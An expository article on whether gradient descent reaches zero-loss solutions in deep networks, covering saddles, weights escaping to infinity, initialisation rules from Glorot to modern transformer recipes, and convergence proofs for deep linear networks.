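# Gradient descent on deep networks: does good initialisation guarantee a zero-loss solution?

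## What can happen to the weights while the loss falls?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from a set of initial weights, called the initialisation. An algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then changes the weights step by step to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct outputs on a set of examples. This procedure has made deep networks, which stack several layers of simple units, successful in image recognition, game playing and language.

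Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. Golikov (2020), in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory*, pointed out that such a local method cannot be guaranteed in general to reach the lowest loss, but said that it always does for networks of practical size. Practitioners, however, observe only that the loss is close to zero when they stop training. The weights may by then be close to a point where the loss is exactly zero, or they may be moving ever further from the origin without approaching such a point.

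### The network and its loss

Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron as a function that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function σ to the result. Common choices of σ are ReLU, which is max(0, z), and softplus, log(1 + e^z), which is a smoothed ReLU. A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it as inputs. The last layer usually has no activation function. With one input, two neurons in the middle ("hidden") layer and one output, the network is

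f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + c,

which has seven adjustable numbers. Biases count as weights from here on, and the vector θ collects all of them.

Given N training examples with inputs x₁, …, x_N and labels y₁, …, y_N, the squared loss is

L(θ) = (1/2N) Σ |f_θ(x_j) − y_j|².

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the network reproduces every label.

This loss is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the outputs. In *On Non-Approximability of Zero Loss Global L² Minimizers by Gradient Descent*, Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2023) illustrate this with a comparison model in which training moves the outputs directly. After time t, each error is multiplied by e^(−t/N), so the loss goes to zero from any start. Real training moves the weights, and the outputs depend on them nonlinearly. In the seven-weight network, swapping the two hidden neurons changes θ but not f, so a perfect fit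 at one θ implies a second perfect fit at another. Halfway between the two, both hidden neurons have identical weights and act as a single neuron. If the data need two neurons, the loss is higher there than at either end. The loss is therefore not convex in the weights, and the usual proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest point do not apply.

### Gradient descent and gradient flow

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

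θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η∇L(θ_k),

where η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. In practice most training estimates the gradient from a random part of the data at each step, a variant with the name stochastic gradient descent.

Much of the theory concerns the limit of very small steps, the gradient flow θ'(t) = −∇L(θ(t)). One step of gradient descent approximates the flow over a time η. The flow has a property that follows from the chain rule in one line:

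dL/dt = ∇L · θ' = −|∇L|² ≤ 0.

The loss never rises along the flow and cannot drop below zero, so it converges to some limit from any initialisation. But this argument does not show how low that limit is, and as Chen and Muñoz Ewald stress, it does not show that the weights converge.

### The lowest possible loss

The infimum of a loss is its greatest lower bound. Finite weights that attain it are a global minimiser, but such weights may not exist. Petersen and Zech give the example e^θ, which has infimum 0 and no minimiser. Its gradient flow from θ = 0 is θ(t) = −log(1 + t), so the value 1/(1 + t) goes to zero while θ goes to minus infinity. Classification losses behave the same way on data that a network can separate, as Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) note for the linear case in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*.

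The infimum of the loss may also lie above zero. Suppose the training set contains the same input twice, once with label 0 and once with label 1. A network gives one output per input, so its best output is ½, and the squared loss cannot go below 1/8 whatever the initialisation.

A network can also be too small to fit its data. A straight line f(x) = wx + b has two weights and cannot pass through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The best line is horizontal at height 1/3, and its loss is 1/9. Chen and Muñoz Ewald extend this counting to deep ReLU networks. If a network has fewer weights than the number of training examples times the number of outputs, then no weights give zero loss for generic training inputs, meaning inputs without special structure. But for inputs that fall into tight clusters with one label each, they had earlier constructed zero-loss weights for networks far below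 this size.

### Where a gradient flow can end

If the weights converge to a finite point, the gradient there must be zero, since otherwise the flow would keep moving them. Such a critical point may be a zero-loss solution, a local minimum with a higher loss than the best one, or a saddle, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) identifies convergence to the last two kinds of point as the way gradient descent can fail on non-convex problems.

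Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, worked out a small case in full. A "student" network, the sum of two ReLU neurons, learns from a "teacher" of the same shape whose weight vectors have length 1 and form an angle of at most 90 degrees. The student trains by gradient flow from small weights, with the squared loss averaged over normally distributed inputs instead of a finite training set. Zero loss is possible because the student can copy the teacher. They proved that every critical point with both student neurons nonzero is either a global minimum or a saddle. From a small start, both student neurons first turn towards the direction midway between the two teacher neurons and approach a saddle there. For perpendicular teacher neurons, the loss is about 0.09 at that saddle and 0.66 with all weights zero, so most of the decrease happens before progress nearly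 stops. From typical starts, the student neurons later separate, each converges to a different teacher neuron, and the loss goes to zero. If the two student neurons start out exactly equal, however, they always receive equal gradients, so they never separate and the flow never reaches zero loss.

The weights may not converge. In an escape to infinity, the norm of θ grows without bound while the loss keeps falling towards a limit, which may be the infimum, as with the loss e^θ, or something higher. Whether escape is possible depends on the architecture. *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* (2026) proves that it cannot happen with the squared loss in linear convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input and have no nonlinear activation. In that setting, gradient flow converges to a critical point from any start.

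For smooth functions in general, the weights can also stay bounded without ever converging to a point. An appendix to *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) discusses an example called the "Mexican hat", a function of two variables with a spiral groove that winds towards the circle of radius 1. At radius r, the groove lies at the angle 1/(1 − r²), which grows without bound as r approaches 1. A gradient flow that starts in the groove therefore circles forever while the function's value falls to its infimum. In *SAD Neural Networks*, Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025) proved that this cannot happen for networks with the usual smooth activation functions, whose gradient flows either converge to a critical point or escape to infinity.

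### Escape and numerical blow-up

Weights can also become huge because the step size is too large. On the loss θ²/2, whose curvature (second derivative) is 1, gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − η at every step. With η = 2.5 the factor is −1.5, so a start at 1 leads to −1.5, 2.25 and −3.375, and the loss climbs from 0.5 to 5.7 in three steps. The gradient flow from the same start converges to zero. For a quadratic loss in many weights, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the limit on the step size as 2 divided by the largest curvature in any direction. The descent lemma also covers losses that are not quadratic. If the curvature nowhere exceeds S, every step with η < 2/S lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero.

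Numerical blow-up raises the loss and can be cured with a smaller step, whereas in escape to infinity the loss falls while the weights grow without bound, even under gradient flow, which has no step size. Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner (2022), in *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods*, use "blow up" for escape to infinity. They also point out that how small a step must be depends on the path the weights follow, so there may be no obvious choice of step size when that path goes to infinity.

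Large steps often harm real networks less than the quadratic example suggests. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes how training with the full gradient usually proceeds. The largest curvature rises until it reaches 2/η, and the loss and gradient fluctuate sharply for a while. The curvature then hovers near 2/η while the loss oscillates but declines on average. Gradient flow tracks gradient descent well only before the curvature reaches that threshold.

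Tarmoun and colleagues use the two-variable loss e^(−x)y² as a warm-up, and it shows how gradient descent can recover from the instability. The curvature in the y direction is 2e^(−x), which shrinks as x grows. With η = 2 and a start at x = 0, y = 0.1, the step size is twice the stability limit. In the first three steps y alternates in sign and grows in magnitude, to −0.3, then 0.88, then −2.0. Large values of y also make x increase faster, and by the third step x has reached about 1.46, where the same step size is stable. The loss goes from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.63, 0.93 and then 0.0007, after which it falls to zero with x near 3.3.

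### Three claims in "training succeeds"

"Training succeeds" can mean that the loss tends to its infimum, that this infimum is zero, or that the weights converge to a global minimiser. The third implies the first, but the cases above show that no other implication among the three holds.

| Case, under gradient flow | Loss tends to its infimum | Infimum is zero | Weights settle at a minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
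| Straight line, three points not on a line | yes | no (1/9) | yes |
| The function e^θ | yes | yes | no, they escape |
| Mexican hat, start in the groove | yes | yes | no, they circle |
| Two ReLU neurons with equal starting weights | no | yes | no |

A zero-loss solution requires a yes in every column. A loss curve that approaches zero is evidence for only the first two.

### Two starts with the same loss

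Chen and Muñoz Ewald give an example with a single weight in which the outcome depends on the start even though a zero-loss solution exists. The model's output is θ/(1 + θ²) and the correct output is 0, so that the loss is

C(θ) = θ²/(2(1 + θ²)²).

As θ increases from 0, the output rises to ½ at θ = 1 and then sinks back towards 0. The loss is thus zero at θ = 0 and approaches zero again when θ is very large. The gradient flow is

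θ' = θ(θ² − 1)/(1 + θ²)³.

For θ between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is negative and the weight moves towards 0. For θ above 1, it is positive and the weight moves outward. At θ = 1 the gradient vanishes and the weight stays there, at the loss's maximum of 1/8. Negative weights behave symmetrically.

The starting points θ = 0.5 and θ = 2 both have loss 0.08. From 0.5, the weight goes to the zero-loss solution. When θ is close to zero, the equation is nearly θ' = −θ, so the weight shrinks exponentially, and the loss reaches 0.0001 after about 4 units of time.

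Starting from 2, the weight grows without bound. When θ is large, the right-hand side is close to 1/θ³, so θ³θ' ≈ 1. Integrating gives θ⁴/4 ≈ t, hence θ ≈ (4t)^(1/4), and the loss is about 1/(2θ²) = 1/(4√t). Running 100 times longer therefore lowers the loss only by a factor of 10. At time 100 the weight is about 4.1 and the loss 0.026; at time 10,000 the weight is about 14 and the loss 0.0025. The loss reaches 0.0001 after about 6 million units of time, when the weight is near 71. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 would need about 60 million steps to get there, compared with about 40 from the other starting point.

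The initial loss alone therefore does not determine which of these things happens, and requiring a lower initial loss does not help here. The weights θ and 1/θ always have the same loss, so every start that leads to the zero-loss solution, however close to it, has a counterpart from which the weight escapes. For example, the starts 0.01 and 100 both have a loss of about 0.00005, but the weight that starts at 100 still grows forever.

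The loss that an escaping run approaches also depends on the data. Suppose the correct output is −½ instead of 0. The model produces −½ at θ = −1. The starting points 0.5 and 2 again have the same loss, now 0.405. From 0.5, the weight decreases through zero to −1 and the loss falls to zero. From 2, the weight escapes as before, but the output only approaches 0, so the loss levels off at 0.125 even though a zero-loss solution exists.

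## What do the usual rules for random starting weights secure?

In the one-weight example, the outcome depended on whether training started above or below 1. For a network with millions of weights, no one has mapped which starting points lead to which outcomes, so practitioners draw each weight at random from a distribution centred on zero. They usually set the biases to zero, and they follow a rule that sets the spread of the distribution.

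### Why the weights must differ

Suppose all seven weights of the small network from the previous section start at zero and σ is ReLU. Both hidden neurons then output 0 for every input. The gradient for w₁ contains the factor a₁, and the gradient for a₁ contains the neuron's output, so both gradients are zero. Only the constant c changes, moving to the average of the labels, so the network remains a constant function.

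Equal nonzero weights are little better, as the two-neuron student showed. The gradient of the squared loss gives the reason:

∂L/∂w₁ = (1/N) Σ (f_θ(x_j) − y_j) a₁ σ'(w₁x_j + b₁) x_j,

and the formula for w₂ is the same with 2 in place of 1. Neurons with equal values of a, w and b therefore stay equal at every step, however many of them the layer has. Random draws remove the problem, since exact ties have probability zero.

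### How a layer changes the size of a signal

A neuron with n inputs z₁, …, z_n computes the sum s = w₁z₁ + … + w_nz_n before it applies its activation function. Let the weights be independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance Var[w]. The cross terms then average to zero, which leaves

Var[s] = n · Var[w] · E[z²].

If the activation function is close to the identity, as tanh is for small inputs, E[z²] is just the variance of the sums in the layer before. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by n · Var[w]. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, asked for this factor to be 1, which gives Var[w] = 1/n_in for a layer with n_in inputs. Gradients pass through the layers in the opposite direction, from the loss back to the input, and the same argument for them gives Var[w] = 1/n_out,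 where n_out is the number of neurons in the layer. Both conditions hold only if the two numbers are equal, so Glorot and Bengio proposed the compromise

Var[w] = 2/(n_in + n_out).

The common heuristic at the time was to draw weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. These weights have variance 1/(3n), so each layer cut the variance of the signal to a third.

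ReLU needs a different rule, because it sets negative sums to zero. The sums are symmetric around zero, so half of their mean square survives: E[z²] is half the variance of the sums in the previous layer. The factor per layer becomes ½ · n · Var[w], and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, accordingly set

Var[w] = 2/n.

With a weight variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs, a layer with 512 inputs gets a standard deviation of 0.0625. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the backward calculation contains the same factor of ½ as the forward one. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that n can be either the number of inputs, n_in, or the number of outputs, n_out. If the backward factors are all 1, the forward factors multiply to a ratio of two layer widths, which does not shrink with depth.

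### Depth and the first step

Small errors in the factor matter because they compound. A factor of 0.9 per layer leaves 0.5% of the signal variance after 50 layers, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117. Both factors come from weights whose standard deviation is only about 5% from the value that gives a factor of 1. In a ReLU network with layers of equal width, Glorot's rule gives a factor of ½, so about a billionth of the variance remains after 30 layers.

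He and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With 14 layers, the two rules gave almost the same error on validation images, 33.90% for Glorot's and 33.82% for theirs. With 22 layers, both networks trained, though the error began to fall earlier with He's rule. With 30 layers, the network with He's rule trained, while the one with Glorot's stalled completely and its gradients vanished. In tanh networks with five hidden layers, Glorot and Bengio's rule had lowered the test error on a synthetic shape-recognition task from 27.15% to 15.60%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it lowered the error only from 55.9% to 52.9%.

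The variance calculation describes an average over many draws. Sussillo and Abbott (2014) showed in *Random Walk Initialization for Training Very Deep Feedforward Networks* that, in a single network, the logarithm of the gradient's length takes a random step at each layer. The variance of this walk is proportional to depth divided by width, and for linear layers it is roughly half that ratio. With 50 linear layers, the gradient's length is therefore typically off by a factor of about 1.6 at width 100 and about 1.2 at width 1,000.

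Orthogonal initialisation removes this scatter in linear networks. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change its length, so signals and gradients keep their full length in every direction and at any depth. A long product of independent Gaussian matrices, even with the right variance, stretches a few directions and shrinks most of the others. Orthogonal initialisation only partly helps ReLU networks, because each layer still discards part of the signal.

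### What the calculation leaves open

All these rules concern the network before its first update. After that, the weights depend on the data and on each other, and Glorot and Bengio noted that simple variance calculations no longer apply.

More basically, the derivation of He's rule does not use the labels. One training set in the previous section contains the same input with both labels, 0 and 1. The rule gives the network the same distribution of starting weights for this set as for one it can fit, yet the loss on this set cannot go below 1/8. The derivation also does not cover local minima or saddles. For very wide networks, there is a proof that gradient descent converges to zero loss from random starting weights on a suitable scale, but it relies on the width as well as the variance.

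He and colleagues found the limits of their rule when they trained a 30-layer network. It did train, but its final validation error was 38.56%, compared with 33.82% for their 14-layer network. Validation errors do not directly show that the training loss was higher. But when the team added layers to a larger model, the training error was also worse during the first 20 epochs (passes through the data), after which they stopped the runs.

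In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of standard deviation σ_w/√n_in, for 25 values of σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain stochastic gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, the network reached at least 99.5% training accuracy at every σ_w, taking 11 epochs at the smallest and about 79 at the largest. But test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest σ_w to 58.6% at the largest, and training for 5,000 epochs did not close the gap. The gap disappeared with a well-tuned recipe that used a larger learning rate, momentum and weight decay (a pull of the weights towards zero).

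In this shallow network, then, the starting scale determined how fast training fitted the data and which fit it found, but had little effect on whether it found one. The network contained batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's signals during training and so protects against a bad starting scale. With 56 or 110 layers, training increasingly failed at large scales.

### Networks that fit random labels

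Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) provided the best-known evidence that ordinary training reaches very low loss, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with a random one, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They then trained several standard architectures by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, using the same settings as for the true labels.

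| Network | Weights (millions) | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1.65 | 100.0% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1.2 | 99.34% | 10.61% |

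Test accuracy was no better than guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels, and the networks also fitted images of pure random noise. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without new tuning.

Zhang and colleagues wrote that AlexNet and the fully connected networks converged to zero training loss, but this is only approximately true. At 99.34% training accuracy, about 330 images were still misclassified, and each contributes a positive loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct inputs with d numbers each, or about 102,000 weights for these images. The proof constructs the weights directly and does not involve gradient descent.

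These experiments make it hard to blame bad local minima for most training failures in networks of this size. They do not isolate the effect of initialisation, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare initialisation rules or name one in their description of the setup. Other settings could also matter, since AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when they turned on weight decay.

### What large models use now

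Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of d numbers and pass that vector through a stack of blocks. Two features of these blocks now do much of what Glorot's and He's rules used to do.

A normalisation layer divides a vector h by its typical size. The common version, RMSNorm, computes g · h/√(mean of h² + ε), where g is a learned gain and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If h grows tenfold, the output stays almost the same, so scale errors no longer compound from layer to layer.

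A residual connection adds a module's output to its input, h + F(h), so variances add across modules instead of multiplying. A model with N blocks has 2N modules, and if each contributes a variance of 1, the total grows to 2N. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) explains that the usual correction, which goes back to the language model GPT-2, is to divide the starting weights at each module's output by √(2N). This keeps the total variance of order one at any depth.

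Current recipes differ in detail. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)), a fifth of He's variance, and divides the output weights by the square root of the number of blocks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) uses 0.5/√d, which matches DeepSeek-V3's value of 0.006 at that model's width (d = 7,168). Trinity normalises both before and after each module, and the gain of the second normalisation starts at one over the square root of the number of layers. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses 0.02 for all layers by default. At d = 2,048, the three standard deviations are 0.014, 0.011 and 0.02, compared with 0.031 under He's rule.

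Width-dependent parameterisations control the size of the first updates as well as the first signal. With one learning rate for all weights, the size of an update relative to the weights changes as the width d grows, so the best learning rate changes too. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, ties both the starting scale and the learning rate to d to keep this ratio steady. Practitioners can then tune the learning rate on a small model and use it for a large one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), tests on transformers cover models of up to 10 billion weights.

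How to carry settings over to deeper models is less settled. *Don't be lazy* (2025) compared scaling module outputs by 1/√L and by 1/L, where L is the depth, in models of up to 128 layers, and found 1/L consistently more efficient. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) still describes transfer under weaker scalings than 1/L as an open dispute. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that μP transfer helps mainly early in training, unless weight decay is also adjusted.

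### Effects on the final loss

Language models end training with a loss far above zero. No initialisation could bring it to zero, because the training data contain identical inputs with different labels, as when the same opening words continue differently in different documents. In *Progressive Residual Warmup*, models with depth-scaled initialisation ended at test losses of roughly 2.3 to 2.7 per token. The practical question is whether a better initialisation lowers the final loss.

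Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, trained transformers of 0.1 to 1.5 billion weights for a single pass over 36 billion tokens, with starting standard deviations of either the standard 1/√d or the much smaller 1/d. The smaller start lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in the smallest model but by only 0.003 in the largest. The gain shrank partly because of the constant ε in RMSNorm. At d = 2,048, the smaller start gives signals a mean square of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, far below the usual ε of 10⁻⁵, so the layer no longer brings them up to standard size. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² reduced the largest model's loss by about 0.038 with the small start and by 0.001 with the standard one. Adding gates to the attention modules, which control how much each part of the module contributes, lowered the loss by about another 0.047, again almost only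 with the small start. Starting deviations below 1/d made the loss worse, because the modules then contributed too little for the network to transform its input.

Other tests found the opposite effect or almost none. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports worse performance with a standard deviation of 0.006 than with 0.02, and a slight improvement from switching off GPT-2's residual scaling. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) traces part of the disagreement to warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In a model with 210 million weights, 0.006 did significantly worse than 0.02 when warm-up was short, but improved when it was longer. Depth-scaled starting weights improved results only negligibly with the optimiser in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025). The best starting scale thus depends on the normalisation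 constant, the attention design, the warm-up and the optimiser, none of which appear in the variance calculation.

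## Which starting points lead a deep linear network to the global minimum?

Proofs about where training ends are easiest to find for networks without activation functions. A deep linear network, usually also without biases, computes

f(x) = W_N ⋯ W_2 W_1 x,

where the matrix W_j holds the weights of layer j. The layers multiply out to a single matrix W, so the network can represent nothing that a single layer could not. The squared loss is convex in W but not in the separate layers. The model therefore keeps one difficulty of deep learning, the multiplication of weights across layers, and drops those that activation functions add.

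A linear network can fit the data exactly only if the labels depend linearly on the inputs, so the infimum of its loss is usually above zero. Narrow layers limit the rank of W, the number of independent directions in its output, and can raise the infimum further. In this section, the global minimum means the lowest loss the architecture allows.

### Two weights and one example

The smallest case has one hidden neuron and one training example with input 1 and label 1. With weights a and b, the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are both zero-loss solutions, but the loss halfway between them, at (0, 0), is 0.5. The gradient flow is

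a' = (1 − ab)b,  b' = (1 − ab)a.

Gradient descent does not move from the origin or from any point where ab = 1. The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls if a and b leave it with the same sign and rises if they leave with opposite signs.

From the start (1, −1), b stays equal to −a, so a' = −(1 + a²)a and the flow approaches the saddle at the origin, where the loss is 0.5. From (1, −0.9), b rises through zero and the flow ends near (1.05, 0.95) with zero loss.

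The difference arises because a² − b² stays constant along the flow, since a·a' = b·b'. Its value is 0.19 at (1, −0.9) and 0 at the origin, so a flow starting at (1, −0.9) cannot end at the origin. It must end where ab = 1, and substituting b = 1/a gives a² − 1/a² = 0.19, hence a ≈ 1.049 and b ≈ 0.954. The flow cannot reach the opposite solution, near (−1.05, −0.95), because a² never falls below 0.19, so a stays positive.

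The same quantity keeps the weights bounded, since

(a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4(ab)².

The first term on the right is constant. The second cannot grow without bound, because the loss would then rise. From (1, −0.9), a² + b² never exceeds 2.01. The output ab cannot stay moderate while a grows towards infinity and b shrinks to zero, because that would change a² − b².

The flow reaches zero loss from every starting point off the line b = −a, and a random starting point lies on this line with probability zero. Convergence is slower from points close to the line. Reducing the loss to 0.0001 takes about 4.8 units of time from (1, −0.9) and about 9.4 from (1, −0.999). Each tenfold reduction in a² − b² adds roughly 2.3 units, the natural logarithm of 10.

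### Conserved quantities in larger networks

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, define a conservation law as a function of the weights that stays constant along the gradient flow for every dataset and every starting point. Such laws are related to symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. In the two-weight network, multiplying a by k and dividing b by k is a symmetry. It moves the weights in the direction (a, −b) without changing the loss, so the loss gradient has no component in that direction. The gradient of ½(a² − b²) is also (a, −b), so this quantity stays constant along the flow.

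Some symmetries do not give a conservation law. In a two-layer linear network with 2×2 matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar list four independent symmetries but only three independent conservation laws. The fourth symmetry, which rotates the two hidden neurons into each other, gives no new law.

For deep linear networks, the matrix

W_(j+1)ᵀ W_(j+1) − W_j W_jᵀ

is constant for each pair of neighbouring layers, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. It follows that the difference between the squared norms of any two layers is also constant. The weights are balanced if all these matrices are zero.

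The conservation laws hold exactly only for gradient flow. In the two-weight network, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². With η = 0.01, a² − b² shrinks by about 3% over the whole run from (1, −0.9). If a² − b² starts at zero, it stays zero, so gradient descent with small steps also converges to the saddle from (1, −1).

### Convergence to a critical point from every start

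Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, proved that gradient flow on the squared loss stays bounded and converges to a critical point from every start. They assume only that the training inputs span the whole input space. Their proof has the same structure as the two-weight argument:

1. The loss never rises, so the network's outputs on the training inputs stay bounded. Because these inputs span the space, the product W stays bounded as well.
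2. The conservation laws tie the layers together, so that no layer can grow without bound while W stays bounded.
3. A theorem of Łojasiewicz states that a bounded gradient flow of an analytic function converges to a critical point. Analytic functions equal their own power series near every point. The squared loss of a linear network is a polynomial in the weights, so it qualifies. Endless circling, as in the Mexican hat, is therefore impossible.

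Escape to infinity thus cannot occur in these networks under gradient flow, whatever the start, though it can in nonlinear ones.

The corresponding theorem for linear convolutional networks, in *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks*, likewise assumes inputs that span the space. It covers several losses besides the squared loss, including the log-cosh loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. The main obstacle is again to show that the weights stay bounded, and the proof treats each filter as a polynomial. If successive filters move along the input one position at a time, applying (1, 2) and then (3, 4) corresponds to

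(1 + 2x)(3 + 4x) = 3 + 10x + 8x²,

so the two filters act as the single filter (3, 10, 8). The loss bounds the combined filter. The individual filters could still grow if one became larger while another shrank, but the differences between their squared norms are constant, which rules this out.

### Global minimum or saddle

The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in fully connected linear networks, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. Gradient flow therefore ends at a global minimum or a saddle. For two layers, Bah and colleagues proved that it reaches a global minimum from almost all starting points, so the exceptions have probability zero if the initial weights are drawn from any distribution with a density.

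The result for three or more layers is weaker. From almost all starts, the product W ends at the best matrix of some rank k, but k may be lower than the architecture allows, and the loss may stay above the infimum. Deeper networks have saddles that are harder to rule out. Near the origin, the loss with two weights is approximately ½ − ab, which curves downward in some directions, but with three weights it is approximately ½ − abc, which has no curvature at the origin.

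For a chain of single weights w₁, …, w_N with the loss ½(w₁⋯w_N − 1)², gradient flow conserves the difference between the squares of any two weights. At a critical point with nonzero loss, at least two weights are zero, so the flow can converge there only if those two weights started with equal magnitude. At any depth, then, the flow reaches zero loss if all the starting weights differ in magnitude.

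The theorem for convolutional networks does not identify the type of critical point reached. It cannot guarantee a global minimum from every start, because it covers the two-weight network (two filters of width one), where starting at (1, −1) leads to the saddle. Even a global minimiser may have positive loss when one wider filter would fit the data exactly. For example, two filters of width two cannot combine into (1, 0, 1), because 1 + x² has no real factors of degree one.

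### Exponential time in depth

A starting point can lead to the global minimum too slowly to be useful. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies chains of k single weights. For losses such as (w₁⋯w_k + 1)², it proves that gradient descent from standard random starting points almost always needs a number of steps exponential in k to get within a fixed distance of the lowest loss.

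One of Shamir's starting points is Glorot's rule, which at width one draws weights with mean zero and variance 1. The product of the weights then also has variance 1, but rare large values account for most of it. A standard normal weight has an average magnitude of about 0.8, so the average magnitude of a product of 20 such weights is only about 0.01. The gradient for each weight has the product of all the others as a factor, so it is also exponentially small in the depth. Shamir showed that the gradient stays this small throughout a neighbourhood of the starting point, and that the weights need exponentially many steps to leave it.

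Gradient descent is slow when every weight starts close to 1 and the target for the product is −1. All the weights shrink together, and their product soon becomes tiny. After a long time one weight turns negative, the others start to grow again, and the loss falls to zero.

At width one, orthogonal initialisation sets each weight to 1 or −1. If their product has the wrong sign, as with the start (1, −1), gradient descent with small steps never converges to the minimum.

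Shamir also proved a nearly matching upper bound, showing that an exponential number of steps suffices in these settings. His proofs cover only layers of width one, but his experiments with 25×25 matrices suggest that wider layers can have the same problem, at least when the target is the negative identity matrix. Sufficiently wide layers avoid it. Wu, Wang and Ma (2019) report in *Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks* that earlier work proved fast convergence from Gaussian initialisation when the width of every layer grows slightly faster than the depth.

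### Balanced starts with a deficiency margin

*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Arora, Golowich and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which gradient descent itself converges quickly. It assumes whitened inputs, meaning inputs that have been linearly transformed so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. The loss is then ½‖W − Φ‖² plus a constant, where Φ is the best linear map for the data and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

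Their theorem requires two things of the starting weights:

- **Approximate balance.** The weights are δ-balanced if ‖W_(j+1)ᵀ W_(j+1) − W_j W_jᵀ‖ ≤ δ for every pair of neighbouring layers.
- **A deficiency margin.** The product W has margin c > 0 if ‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c. Here σ_min is the smallest singular value, the least factor by which a matrix stretches a vector in its principal directions.

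Every rank-deficient matrix lies at least σ_min(Φ) away from Φ, so a positive margin means the starting loss is below the loss of every such matrix. Since the loss keeps falling, W never becomes rank-deficient, and its singular values stay at or above c. Balance spreads these singular values evenly over the layers, so no layer becomes small enough to stop the gradient.

Under both conditions, and with a small enough step size η, the loss above the infimum drops below ε after

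(1/(η c^(2(N−1)/N))) · log(ℓ(0)/ε)

steps, where N is the number of layers and ℓ(0) the starting value of ½‖W − Φ‖². Optimisation theory calls this a linear rate: the excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

In the two-weight network, Φ = 1 and the margin condition becomes |ab − 1| < 1, which means the starting loss must be below 0.5, the loss at the saddle. The start (1, −1) has no margin, although it is perfectly balanced. The start (100, 0.005) has a margin of 0.5 but is far from balanced. Gradient flow from there would reach zero loss smoothly, but one step of gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves b to about 5 and raises the loss from 0.125 to about 125,000. Arora and colleagues call both conditions necessary in the sense that training may fail if either is missing. It can still succeed, as it does from (1, −0.9), which also has no margin.

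The constants in the theorem are very conservative. For a = b = √½, the margin is 0.5, and the theorem applies only to step sizes up to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. At that size, it guarantees a loss of 0.0001 after 5.6 million steps, while gradient descent with η = 0.1 reaches that loss in 20 steps.

Arora and colleagues also proposed a random start that is balanced by construction, drawing the product W first and then dividing it evenly among the layers. For networks with one output, they proved that small starts of this kind satisfy the conditions with constant probability. The chance of a margin is close to one half when the start is small, since about half of all directions point towards the target.

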